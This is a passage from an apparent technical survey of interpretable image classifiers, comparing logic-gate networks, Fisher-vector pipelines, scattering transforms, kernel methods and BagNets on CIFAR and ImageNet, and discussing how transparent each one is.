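On CIFAR-10, the copied network is almost 25 points more accurate than the medium convolutional network trained on thresholded pixels. Much of this gap seems to come from the wiring. When Fojcik's team connected the eight-layer network at random instead of following the teacher, accuracy fell by 15.6 points, to roughly 77%. The randomly wired network was still trained to imitate the teacher, but its accuracy was much closer to that of networks trained only on pixels and labels.

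The residual stream matters more as networks get deeper. On CIFAR-100, leaving it out when converting an ordinary ResNet made little difference with eight layers, but the converted network lost 6.4 points of accuracy with 20 layers and 15.8 with 32. In an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, narrowing the stream to three bits did not reduce accuracy after brief retraining, while narrowing it to one bit reduced accuracy by 4.85 points.

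The stream isn't enough by itself. Fojcik and colleagues also added it to the flat network from *LILogic Net*, trained without a teacher. With eight layers, the stream brought MNIST accuracy back up from 61.6% to 97.8%. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network with the stream still scored at most 50%, below the 53.7% of a single-layer network.

Size complicates the comparison. The copied network needs 13.3 billion two-input gate operations per image, more than 200 times the 61 million of the largest convolutional logic network. The count of 6.39 million tables understates its size because each table works at many positions in the image. Even a reduced eight-layer version, which scores 90.04%, needs 670 million operations. No experiment has trained a logic network of that size from scratch. More gates alone would probably not close the gap, given how soon the wider networks of Park and colleagues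 stopped improving.

### Readable parts and readable models

Anyone can read the tables in *ResoLUT*, but together they reproduce most of what a black-box ResNet learned. If the ResNet was hard to understand because of the function it computes, copying that function into tables can't make it much easier to understand.

Tables in later layers are harder to interpret than those in the first. An entry in the first layer refers to the brightness of particular pixels, but one in the twelfth might mean "output 1 if channel 45 is above its seventh cutoff at the top left and below its third in the centre". To understand that entry, a reader has to know what channel 45 detects. Like the channels of the original ResNet, channel 45 has no name, and its value depends on the votes of hundreds of trees whose inputs are other unnamed channels, and so on back to the pixels.

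Requiring a classifier to be made of logic gates therefore excludes very little. Petersen and colleagues point out that digital hardware consists of logic gates, so a ResNet running on a chip is already an enormous logic circuit. A person can understand a classifier only if it has few enough parts to follow or intermediate results that mean something, and building it from logic gates guarantees neither.

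Logic circuits do have the advantage of being easier to check by computer. *LILogic Net* cites work by Kresse and others showing that programs called SAT solvers can prove properties of logic-gate networks, including robustness. Such a proof can show that certain changes to an image will never alter the network's answer, but it doesn't explain how the network recognises an object such as a ship.

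The private chains of An and colleagues come closer to being readable. In one 100-layer CIFAR-10 circuit, 88.4% of the gates passed on the previous value unchanged, and nearly all the rest combined it with one bit of the image. The average chain therefore has about eleven gates that do more than pass on a value, and a reader could write it out as a short formula about individual pixels. But a network of this kind combines the votes of 12,000 chains, and its accuracy is 56.41%.

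## How accurate were hand-engineered features before AlexNet?

Until 2012, the most accurate classifiers for photographs used hand-engineered features instead of learning directly from pixels. Researchers designed measurements of small patches, combined them into one long list of numbers per image, and trained a weighted sum on that list. The results don't count as raw-pixel accuracy, but they are a useful baseline. The same kind of linear classifier scores about 37% on CIFAR-10 pixels, so most of any improvement must come from the features.

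### Describing a patch with SIFT

The most common measurement was David Lowe's SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which describes a patch by the directions in which its brightness changes. In *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues (2013) applied it to patches of 24×24 pixels. SIFT divides each patch into a 4×4 grid of 6×6-pixel cells.

At each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right one, and does the same vertically. If the differences are 30 and 40, the change has a strength of √(30² + 40²) = 50 and a direction of about 53°. The program keeps eight running totals for each cell, for directions 45° apart. Since 53° lies between 45° and 90°, it adds 41 to the 45° total and 9 to the 90° total. The full method also shares each pixel's contribution between neighbouring cells and gives pixels near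 the edge of the patch less weight. Sixteen cells with eight totals each give 128 numbers.

These 128 numbers, called a descriptor, change less than the pixels do when the lighting or position changes. Brightening the whole patch doesn't change the differences between pixels. Doubling the contrast doubles all 128 numbers, but the program then rescales the list to a fixed length, which cancels the doubling. If an edge moves by one pixel, most of it stays in the same cell.

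HOG, which some of the Tsetlin machines also used, applies the same idea to a whole object. It covers the object with a grid of cells and rescales each cell relative to its neighbours. It often treats a change from dark to light the same as one from light to dark, so reversing the contrast has no effect. Because HOG keeps the object's layout, researchers used it mostly to locate objects, while SIFT was more common for naming them.

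### From 10,000 patches to one list

Sánchez and colleagues shrank large photographs to about 100,000 pixels and took a patch every four pixels at five scales, which gave roughly 10,000 descriptors per image. They then used principal components to reduce each descriptor from 128 numbers to 64.

The simplest way to summarise so many descriptors is to count visual words. A clustering program groups descriptors from many images, and the centre of each group becomes a "word", such as a horizontal edge or a corner. Each patch in a new image counts towards the word nearest its descriptor. The image becomes a list of word counts, much as a document can be reduced to counts of its words.

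Counting discards how well each patch fits its word. A Fisher vector keeps some of that information. It describes each word k by an average μ_k, a standard deviation σ_k and a share w_k of all patches, and records two values for each of the 64 descriptor numbers:

average part = 1/(T√w_k) · Σ γ_t(k) · (x_t − μ_k)/σ_k

spread part = 1/(T√(2w_k)) · Σ γ_t(k) · [((x_t − μ_k)/σ_k)² − 1]

Here x_t is the descriptor number for patch t, T is the number of patches, and γ_t(k) is the probability that patch t belongs to word k. The sums run over all patches.

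Suppose a word has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and three images each contain two patches that belong to it. The patches have values 5 and 5 in the first image, 3 and 7 in the second, and 7 and 7 in the third. The word count is 2 for all three images. Ignoring constant factors, the average and spread parts are (0, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), so a linear classifier can tell the images apart.

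Sánchez and colleagues compared the two encodings, using lists of equal length, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of about 10,000 photographs with 20 classes. Fisher vectors with 256 words had a mean average precision of 61.8%, and counts of 32,000 words had 56.7%. Mean average precision is high when a classifier ranks the images that contain an object above those that don't.

The program next takes the square root of each number in the vector, keeping its sign, so that a repeated pattern such as a brick wall doesn't dominate, and then rescales the vector to length 1. Spatial pooling restores some information about position by computing one vector for the whole picture and one each for the top, middle and bottom, then joining all four. This lets the classifier distinguish blue at the top from blue at the bottom.

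The last step is a linear support vector machine for each class, a weighted sum trained to score images of that class above all others, preferably by a clear margin. Only this step uses the labels. The words and principal components are also learned, but from unlabelled patches, so the pipeline's design is hand-engineered but not all of its numbers are.

### The ImageNet challenge from 2010 to 2012

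The ImageNet challenge ranked entries by top-5 error. In 2010 it attracted 35 submissions from 11 teams, according to ImageNet's overview slides. ImageNet's official results list NEC-UIUC first, with an error of 28.2%. The team combined SIFT with local binary patterns, which record whether a pixel's neighbours are brighter or darker than it is. Xerox's research centre (XRCE) came second with Fisher vectors, and its researchers Perronnin and Sánchez won in 2011 with compressed Fisher vectors.

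In the results published by ImageNet (2012), the best entry without a neural network came from ISI, a team at the University of Tokyo. The entry added up the scores of linear classifiers trained on Fisher vectors of four kinds of descriptor. A team from Oxford and a joint team from XRCE and the French institute INRIA were less than a percentage point behind.

| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
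|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC, winner | SIFT and local binary patterns | 28.2% |
| 2010 | XRCE | Fisher vectors | 33.6% |
| 2011 | XRCE, winner | compressed Fisher vectors | 25.8% |
| 2012 | ISI, best without a neural network | Fisher vectors of four descriptors | 26.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, supplied images only | convolutional networks | 16.4% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, extra training images | convolutional networks | 15.3% |

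AlexNet, by Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, used raw colour values as input. It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters, and took about a week to train on two graphics processors. When trained only on the supplied images, it had an error rate 9.8 percentage points lower than ISI's, and ISI made 1.6 times as many errors. Training on extra images widened the gap to 10.9 points, but the 9.8-point gap is the fairer comparison.

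*High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification* (Sánchez and Perronnin, 2011) reports the best-known result for hand-built features. Averaging the scores of two Fisher-vector models, one using SIFT features and the other colour, gave 74.3% top-5 and 54.3% top-1 accuracy. These figures are for the 2010 test set, though later papers sometimes list them beside results from the 2012 challenge. AlexNet reached 83.0% top-5 accuracy on the 2010 set, 8.7 points higher, so the Fisher-vector models made about 1.5 times as many top-5 errors. Part of the gap may be because AlexNet also trained on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the images and the Fisher-vector models did not.

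### Where the accuracy came from

SIFT descriptors were not enough by themselves. One 2010 entry, from SRI International, trained a sparse linear model on features built from the 1,000 visual words that the organisers supplied. Its top-5 accuracy was only 25%. Sánchez and Perronnin's experiments on the same challenge show how much the later steps added:

| Fisher vectors | Numbers per image | Top-5 accuracy |
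|---|---|---|
| SIFT, 16 words | 2,048 | 32.7% |
| SIFT, 256 words | 32,768 | 46.2% |
| the same, with eight image regions | 262,144 | 56.1% |
| SIFT, 1,024 words, four regions, ten times as many patches, longer training | about 524,000 | 67.9% |
| the same, averaged with a colour model | about 1,048,000 | 74.3% |

Longer vectors helped more when the task was harder. Going from 16 words to 256 added 13.5 points of accuracy with all 1,000 classes, but only 0.7 points (from 97.5% to 98.2%) with ten of them.

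In 2013, Sánchez and colleagues needed only about 65,500 numbers per image, rather than a million, to reach 73.1%. They used dense patches, colour and a better balance of training examples, with no spatial pooling. A linear classifier on those features has about 65 million weights for the 1,000 classes, close to AlexNet's 60 million parameters, but it was about ten points less accurate than AlexNet. With only 4,096 numbers per image, accuracy was still 64.2%.

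There is no published figure for a linear classifier on raw ImageNet pixels, so the gain from designed features is harder to measure, but two other results give a rough range. The linear classifier that received only each photograph's average colour was about 1% accurate. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) reports 26.1% top-1 accuracy for a linear classifier on the outputs of a scattering transform, a fixed set of wavelet filters. A weighted sum of pixels should do worse, since it can't tolerate even small shifts. Fisher vectors reached 54.3%, which suggests that designed features added between 28 and 53 points. The gain is probably near the top of that range, because weighted sums of pixels perform poorly even on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

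### Fisher vectors with a neural classifier

Perronnin and Larlus (2015), in *Fisher Vectors Meet Neural Networks*, kept the Fisher vectors but replaced the linear classifier with a stack of fully connected layers. Zarka and colleagues list this hybrid at 55.6% top-1 on ImageNet, against 56.5% for AlexNet. Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017), in *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, report that the 55.6% came from a private communication and was measured on a single crop of each test image. They give AlexNet 56.9%, so the hybrid is about one point behind on either AlexNet figure.

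Learned convolutional filters were therefore not necessary to match AlexNet's accuracy. However, the hybrid is not a transparent classifier, because it relied on an opaque network to make its decisions. ResNet-50 also later surpassed its accuracy, reaching 76.1%.

The linear version fell further behind with more classes. On about 10,000 ImageNet classes, Sánchez and colleagues reached 21.9% top-1 accuracy, while a network by Krizhevsky and colleagues reached 32.6%. That is a gap of 10.7 points, and an error rate about 1.2 times the network's.

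### How transparent was the pipeline?

A programmer can write down every operation in the hand-engineered pipeline, and most have a clear purpose. SIFT measures edge directions, and a Fisher vector measures how an image's patches differ from typical ones. A programmer can also display a visual word by collecting the patches closest to it. In these respects the pipeline is easier to understand than AlexNet, which learned its filters in training and gave them no stated purpose.

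The final numbers are much harder to interpret. One of them might measure how widely the 17th principal component varies among patches near word 212 in the bottom third of the picture. That component mixes all 128 edge totals, so it doesn't correspond to any one direction or cell. Leaving the descriptors unmixed would make the final numbers clearer, but doing so lowered the PASCAL VOC score from 61.8% to 54.5%.

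The pipeline comes close to providing additive evidence. Before the square root, a Fisher vector is a sum over patches, so a linear classifier's score splits exactly into one contribution per patch. Taking the square root of the total breaks this split, because √(a + b) is not √a + √b. Omitting the square root to keep the split exact would have lowered the PASCAL VOC score by 4.5 points, to 57.3%. Rescaling the vector to length 1 preserves the split, since it divides every contribution within a region by the same number.

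The full model is too large to work through by hand. The final step of the 74.3% system alone has about a billion weights, roughly 17 times as many as all of AlexNet. At five seconds per multiplication, computing all 1,000 class scores would take about 166 years, even with the Fisher vectors already computed. The 4,096-number version would take about eight months, and its top-1 accuracy was 39.7%.

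Some entrants used features that anyone could understand. In the 2012 dog-breed contest, the University of Jena's team found a dog's head by searching for three circles in a triangle, representing the eyes and nose. The team reported to ImageNet that this failed when the dog had dark fur, the light was bad, or the head was out of the picture. Its mean average precision was 24.6%, the lowest of the three teams, although its system differed from the others in many ways besides the head detector. ISI won with 32.3%, using Fisher vectors and no description of what a dog looks like.

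## What can fixed filters and kernels achieve without learned layers?

Engineers developed SIFT and HOG largely by trial and error. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat instead started from the requirement that small shifts and distortions of a picture should change its description only slightly. This led to the scattering transform, which is layered like a convolutional network but uses filters fixed in advance, so only the final classifier is trained. The transform reads raw pixels, but its scores belong with those of hand-engineered features because people chose its filters.

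### From pixels to scattering coefficients

A wavelet is a small striped filter whose values form a wave that fades out within a few pixels and add up to zero. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) uses wavelets in pairs, where the second has the same stripes as the first, shifted by a quarter of a period. If the two wavelets' responses to a patch are a and b, the program keeps only the modulus, √(a² + b²).

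If the responses are 3 and 4, the modulus is 5. If the stripes in the picture then move by a quarter of a period, the responses become −4 and 3, and the modulus is still 5. The modulus therefore measures how strong the stripes are but not their exact position. Bruna and Mallat show that it is essentially the only operation that meets their conditions on stability and on preserving the strength of the signal.

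The program then averages the modulus over a window 2^J pixels wide. With x for the image, ψ_λ for the wavelet with scale and direction λ, φ for the averaging window and ⋆ for sliding a filter across an image, the coefficients are

S₀ = x ⋆ φ

S₁(λ₁) = |x ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ φ

S₂(λ₁, λ₂) = ||x ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ ψ_λ₂| ⋆ φ

First-order coefficients contain about the same information as SIFT, namely how much edge there is in each direction. Averaging loses the arrangement of a wavelet's modulus values, so a row of 2, 2, 2, 2 and a row of 4, 0, 4, 0 both become 2. The second round of wavelets detects stripes in the modulus itself, so it doesn't respond to the first row but responds strongly to the second.

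With three scales and eight directions, a grey image has 217 coefficients at each position: one plain average, 24 of first order and 192 of second order. Bruna and Mallat found that third-order coefficients held at most 3.6% of the signal's energy (the sum of its squares) in photographs of everyday objects, and that including them barely improved digit recognition.

### What is proved about shifts and distortions

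Let τ(u) be the distance and direction in which a distortion moves the point u. The proof bounds how far the description S can move:

‖S(distorted x) − S(x)‖ ≤ C · m · ‖x‖ · (2^(−J) · max|τ| + max|∇τ|)

Here m is the number of rounds, C is a constant, and ∇τ measures local stretching. The full bound has a further term, which is negligible for smooth distortions. If the whole picture shifts, nothing stretches and only the first term remains, which halves when the averaging window doubles. If someone writes a digit 5% wider, the second term is 0.05 regardless of the window's size.

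A simpler method describes an image by the strength of each frequency across the whole picture. Shifting the picture doesn't change this description, but the method fails on stretching, because a slight stretch moves fine stripes to a different frequency. Each wavelet covers a band of frequencies, so the stripes usually stay within the same band.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a 3 and an 8 will end up far apart. Bruna and Mallat also prove that the transform never increases the distance between two images, so it can help only by shrinking irrelevant differences more than relevant ones. That should work when images in a class differ mainly by shifts and distortions, as with handwriting. It helps less when a class contains objects that look as different as sailing boats and container ships.

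### Digits and small photographs

In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) fitted the same linear classifier to pixels and to scattering coefficients. Using scattering coefficients instead of pixels reduced the error on MNIST from 7.4% to 0.8%, slightly below LeNet-5's 0.95%, and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 39.5% to 72.3%. The filters were set without using labelled images, so the improvement comes from the fixed transform.

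Bruna and Mallat had reached a lower error on MNIST, 0.43%, with a more flexible final classifier, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. The convolutional network they compared it with had an error of 0.53%. The fixed filters helped most when labelled digits were scarce. With 300 training images, a simple classifier on scattering coefficients had an error of 4.7%, against 7.18% for the convolutional network. The network matched the simple classifier at around 10,000 images.

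*Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (Oyallon and Mallat, 2014) reports 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with first-order scattering coefficients and 80.3% with the second order added. Oyallon and Mallat then applied the second round of wavelets across directions as well as positions, so that it could respond to corners, and used the labels to select about 2,000 features. The final accuracy was 82.3%, again with a Gaussian kernel.

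| Benchmark | Scattering | Convolutional network of 2014 | Accuracy gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.3% | 91.8% | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.8% | 65.4% | 8.6 | 1.2 |

The gap to a more recent baseline is wider, with EfficientNet-B0 trained from scratch 11.8 points ahead on CIFAR-10. Still, a single fixed transform comes within half a point of the composite of 22 Tsetlin machines.

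Adding more fixed layers doesn't seem to close the gap with learned networks. Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre (2014), in *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering*, tested two fixed wavelet layers on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. These layers scored 68.8%, slightly more than the 66.2% from the first two layers of a network trained on ImageNet, but all seven layers of that network together scored 85.5%. A third wavelet layer did not reduce the errors, and the team concluded that filters from the third layer on probably have to be learned.

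### Five steps up on ImageNet

The 26.1% that a linear classifier on scattering coefficients scores on ImageNet is the lowest of five results from the same paper. Zarka and colleagues described each photograph by 1,539 coefficients at each of 14×14 positions, about 300,000 numbers in all, and then added learned parts:

| What follows the scattering transform | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| linear classifier | 26.1% |
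| neural classifier with two hidden layers | 42.0% |
| learned sparse code, linear classifier | 51.6% |
| learned sparse code, neural classifier | 59.2% |
| the same, with an extra matrix trained freely | 62.8% |

A sparse code describes a list of numbers β as a mixture of a few entries from a dictionary. The dictionary is a matrix D with 2,048 columns, and the code α says how much of each column to use. The best code is the one that minimises

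½‖Dα − β‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of α), with no entry below zero

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total size of the code's entries, weighted by λ. In the simplest case, where each column of D copies one number, β = (3, 0.5) and λ = 1 give the code (2, 0), because the larger number shrinks by 1 and the smaller one becomes 0.

Real dictionary columns overlap, so the program finds the code in steps:

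α_n = max(0, α_(n−1) + Dᵀ(β − Dα_(n−1)) − λ_n)

In each step, the algorithm subtracts the part of the input that the current code reconstructs, compares the remainder with every dictionary column, adds the matches to the code, and sets anything below the threshold λ_n to zero. The threshold starts high and falls by a constant factor to its final value, so the strongest components enter first. Twelve such steps have the form of a twelve-layer network in which every layer uses the same dictionary. To reduce classification errors, training jointly adjusts the dictionary, the final threshold, the classifier, and a layer that first reduces the 1,539 channels to 256.

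The trained code uses only about 80 dictionary columns per position, or about 4% of the dictionary, and its reconstruction error is half as large as the input. Most of what it discards seems irrelevant to the class, since a neural classifier given only the reconstruction still scored 56.9%, compared with 42.0% without a sparse code.

Zarka and colleagues prove that the steps converge quickly if the number of columns in use, multiplied by the largest overlap between two columns, is below one half. In the trained network the product is about 60, so the proof does not apply. They therefore measured convergence and found that the relative squared error was only 0.02 after twelve steps, so the network does solve the stated problem in practice.

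In the last row of the table, the steps still subtract Dα, but they compare the remainder with the columns of a second matrix, W, which training can set freely. Accuracy rises by 3.6 points, but the output no longer minimises the stated quantity, so "sparse code" is now only the name of the design that the layers came from. Zarka and colleagues kept the less accurate version for their analysis because they could say what it computes.

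This directly measures how much accuracy is lost in exchange for mathematical meaning, and 3.6 points is not a large loss. But even the 59.2% score depends on a neural network with two hidden layers of 4,096 units to make the decision. The most accurate version with a linear decision scores 51.6%, 24.5 points behind ResNet-50 and a little below the 54.3% of linear Fisher vectors, though on a different test set. A reader of that version still has to work out what 2,048 dictionary columns stand for.

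### Learned layers on top of fixed ones

Other researchers used scattering to find out which parts of a network need to be learned. Oyallon and colleagues fed scattering coefficients into a ten-layer ResNet and scored 68.7% on ImageNet, against 68.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18 with slightly fewer parameters. On CIFAR-10, a similar hybrid reached 93.1%, about three points below the best network in their comparison. *Compressing the Input for CNNs with the First-Order Scattering Transform* (2018) reports competitive ImageNet accuracy from first-order coefficients alone, which replace each image's 150,528 colour values with 58,800 numbers.

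These hybrids are as opaque as the ResNets inside them. Their main advantage is with small training sets. When trained on 500 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the hybrid of Oyallon and colleagues scored 54.7%, compared with 46.5% for the ordinary network.

In another experiment by the same team, three learned layers processed each 16×16 window separately, and only the final fully connected layers combined information across windows. Accuracy was 57.0%, the same as AlexNet's. The first learned layer was partly interpretable because it mostly averaged over nearby directions, which makes its output less sensitive to small rotations.

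Zarka, Guth and Mallat then added learned matrices between the wavelet layers. At each position, a matrix mixes the channels (the outputs of the different filters), while only the fixed wavelet filters combine neighbouring pixels. They also added learned thresholding layers, on the theory that wavelets separate the classes and thresholds remove the variation within each class.

Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021) showed in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks* that the thresholds were unnecessary. Their network keeps the learned mixing, and its only nonlinear step is the modulus. It matched a ResNet's accuracy once they added a bypass that also passes on the wavelet responses without the modulus.

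| Learned parts besides the final linear classifier | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72.3% | 27.0% |
| channel mixing and thresholding layers | 92.4% | 70.3% |
| channel mixing, modulus only | 88.3% | 64.1% |
| channel mixing, modulus and bypass | 92.3% | 69.9% |
| ordinary ResNet (20 layers, 18 on ImageNet) | 91.2% | 69.8% |

The proposed explanation for the result is that a linear classifier needs features whose averages differ between classes. If an object can appear anywhere in the image, a striped filter responds to it positively as often as negatively, so the average response is zero for every class. The modulus of the response discards the phase, which is the position of the stripes, and is never negative, so its average can differ between ships and frogs.

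To test this, Guth and colleagues replaced the modulus, which discards the phase, with a function that keeps the phase and shrinks weak responses. Without the bypass, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 88.3% to 63.3%, below the scattering transform with no learned mixing at all. Three other phase-preserving functions did slightly worse. With the bypass, the best of the four reached 83.0%, against 92.3% for the modulus. The evidence is strong for this architecture but indirect for ordinary networks. The paper does prove that ordinary networks could closely approximate the modulus using four shifted copies of a filter.

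An image classifier can use fixed, known spatial filters and still match ResNet-18's accuracy. Everything it learns is then in the matrices that mix its channels, which nobody can yet interpret. Zarka, Guth and Mallat list the properties of these matrices as a major open problem.

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) describe this difficulty in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* by distinguishing generic from specific interpretability. A network has generic interpretability if its architecture follows a known algorithm whatever the weights are, and specific interpretability if its trained weights correspond to a known algorithm. Ordinary training tends to preserve generic interpretability but destroy specific interpretability, much as freeing the matrix W did.

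Zhang and colleagues start with a convolutional network whose weights compute the scattering transform exactly, then penalise the squared distance the weights move during training. The filters still looked like wavelets after training. On four sets of textures, materials and satellite images, this network was the most accurate when training images were very scarce. On the materials set, which looks least like pure texture, a rival method that keeps the wavelets fixed and learns only how to combine their outputs overtook it as the training data grew. Zhang and colleagues report no result on ImageNet, where the weights would presumably have to move further.

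### Classifying by similarity

A kernel classifier needs no layers. It stores training images x₁ to x_n and compares a new image x with each of them using a fixed similarity function k, called the kernel. The score for a class is

s(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + α_n k(x, x_n)

and training sets only the weights α. The Gaussian kernel, e^(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as their pixels differ more. On raw MNIST pixels, Bruna and Mallat measured 1.4% error with it, about a fifth of a linear classifier's. It needs many examples, though, because a digit moved by two pixels no longer resembles its own copy. With 300 training images the error was 15.4%, and replacing the pixels with scattering coefficients cut it to 5.6%.

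Comparing patches instead of whole images can give a better similarity function. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) clustered small patches from the training images without using labels, then recorded how close each patch of a new image was to each cluster centre. A linear classifier on these records, pooled within each quarter of the image, scored 79.6% on CIFAR-10. Oyallon and Mallat list similar later dictionary methods at about 83%.

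In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, Thiry, Arbel and colleagues (2021) simplified the method further. Their dictionary consists of patches picked from the training images. The program first whitens the patches, rescaling them to cancel the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels, and then finds which dictionary patches are nearest to each patch of the new image. A linear classifier using these matches came close to the 87% to 90% accuracy that much more elaborate kernels reach on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the method beat earlier representations that involved no learning, including linear scattering.

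Those elaborate kernels come from neural networks. The neural tangent kernel measures whether a small change to a network's weights that raises the score of one image would also raise the score of another:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the network's output for x changes with each weight. As layers get wider, this similarity changes less and less during training. In the limit of infinite width it is fixed from the start, and training the network becomes equivalent to fitting a kernel classifier. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, computed the limit for a convolutional network and got 77% on CIFAR-10.

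*Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (Shankar, Fang and colleagues, 2020) compares a trained network with a matching Myrtle kernel. The network uses only 3×3 convolutions, 2×2 average pooling and a step that replaces negative values with zero. Each of these operations has a counterpart in the kernel that acts on similarities instead of features. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 96% and the kernel 90%, so the kernel made 2.5 times as many errors. Since the two share an architecture, most of the difference probably comes from the network's ability to learn its own features.

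Exact kernels of this kind are hard to test on ImageNet because they require computing the similarity of every pair of training images. CIFAR-10 has about 1.25 billion such pairs, and ImageNet has about 820 billion.

### Is a stored training set transparent?

A kernel classifier's score is an exact sum with one term per stored training image, so a program can list the training images that contributed most to the label "ship". However, the terms don't show which part of the new image mattered.

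The list can also mislead. The weights α come from solving for all the images at once, so each weight depends on all the others. A stored image of a ship may have a large weight only because it corrects for a similar-looking airplane. The top few images may also account for little of a score that is the sum of 50,000 small terms.

How much a single term explains depends on the kernel. With the Gaussian kernel on pixels, anyone can check why two digits count as similar by laying one over the other. A Myrtle kernel computes the similarity of two photographs through ten layers of calculations on pairs of positions. Each calculation has a known formula with no learned weights, but the result is a single number that doesn't show what the photographs have in common.

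A person also could not carry out the computation by hand. If a Gaussian kernel classifier kept all 60,000 MNIST digits, comparing one new digit with them would take 47 million multiplications. At five seconds each, that would take about seven and a half years, compared with eleven hours for the linear classifier.

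## How much can be recognised from small patches added together?

Fisher vectors classify a photograph from a pool of small patches, using measurements that people designed to describe each patch. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) keeps the pool of patches but trains a deep network to describe them. In the resulting models, called BagNets, each patch's contribution to the decision is known exactly, but a black box computes it.

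### From patches to a decision

A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters. Two 3×3 filters in a row draw on a 5×5 region and three draw on a 7×7 region, so after many layers a feature can depend on the whole image. A 1×1 filter only combines the channels at one position, so it doesn't widen the region. Brendel and Bethge kept just a few 3×3 filters, which limited each feature to a patch of 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels. According to their code page, *bag of local features models*, users don't have to cut up the image, because running the network over the whole image is equivalent to processing each patch separately.

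The network turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, called features. A linear layer converts these features into evidence for each class, and the score for a class is its average evidence over all patches.

Suppose an image has two patches with two features each. Patch A has features (2, 1), patch B has (0, 3), and the weights for "cat" are (3, −1). There are two ways to compute the score:

- Weight, then average: A gives 3·2 − 1·1 = 5 and B gives 3·0 − 1·3 = −3, so the average is 1.
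- Average, then weight: the average features are (1, 2), which give 3·1 − 1·2 = 1.

The order makes no difference because both steps are linear. Patch A therefore contributed exactly 2.5 to the score and patch B −1.5, and changing B would not alter A's contribution. A nonlinear step, such as the square root used for Fisher vectors, would make A's contribution depend on B.

A class's score splits exactly into contributions from each patch, but its probability does not, because it also depends on the other classes' scores. A reader can compare two classes by subtracting one's evidence from the other's in each patch, just as one can subtract a linear classifier's templates.

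Averaging discards the arrangement of the patches. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

### Accuracy by patch size

In the table below, the top-5 figures for BagNets and ResNet-50 come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The top-1 figure for BagNet-17 comes from *PatchGuard* (2020), a paper on protecting classifiers from misleading stickers.

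| Network | Region behind one feature | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9×9 | – | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17×17 | 56.5% | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33×33 | – | 86.4% |
| AlexNet | whole image | 56.5% | 83.6% (contest entry) |
| VGG-16 | whole image | – | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 76.1% | 92.9% |

VGG-16 is a convolutional network from 2014. Brendel and Bethge report slightly higher figures for their own models, 80.5% for BagNet-17 and 87.6% for BagNet-33.

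BagNet-17 matches AlexNet's top-1 accuracy, even though each of its patches covers only 0.6% of the picture. AlexNet's top-5 figure is higher partly because its contest entry averaged several networks. BagNet-17 also beats the best Fisher-vector system, which used larger patches and had 74.3% top-5 accuracy on the 2010 test images. Much of AlexNet's advantage over hand-engineered features could therefore have come from better descriptions of small patches.

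ResNet-50 is the matched baseline because it has almost the same design as the BagNets. BagNet-17 trails it by 19.6 points in top-1 accuracy and makes 1.8 times as many errors. The BagNet with 33-pixel patches trails it by 6.5 points in top-5 accuracy and makes 1.9 times as many errors.

The smallest patches don't need such a deep network. Thiry and colleagues' patch dictionary, followed by a classifier with one hidden layer, was competitive on ImageNet with a BagNet of similar patch size.

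The gap between BagNets and ResNets is much smaller with fewer classes. On ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, BagNet-17 scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 99.6% in the *PatchGuard* experiments. On CIFAR-10, BagNets with 9-, 17- and 33-pixel patches scored 76.4%, 85.4% and 91.3%, compared with 97.0% for a ResNet. The CIFAR-10 images had been enlarged sixfold, so a 17-pixel patch covers about 3×3 original pixels, or slightly more because enlarging blends neighbouring pixels.

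### What a reader can and cannot inspect

BagNets offer only one of the four kinds of transparency, additive evidence. A reader can see exactly where the evidence for a class lies and how it adds up, but not why a patch counts as evidence, because a deep network computes each patch's 2,048 features and none of them has a stated meaning.

The patches are small enough to look at, so a person can collect the highest-scoring ones and guess which features the network uses. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets recognise the tench, a large fish, partly by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. Text is the main evidence for "book jacket", so a BagNet confuses book jackets with printed T-shirts and websites. The network misclassified one photograph of a cleaver as "Granny Smith" because slices of green cucumber had edges like an apple's.

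These guesses are useful for finding mistakes, but they don't explain the computation. Two patches can have similar features without sharing anything a person would notice.

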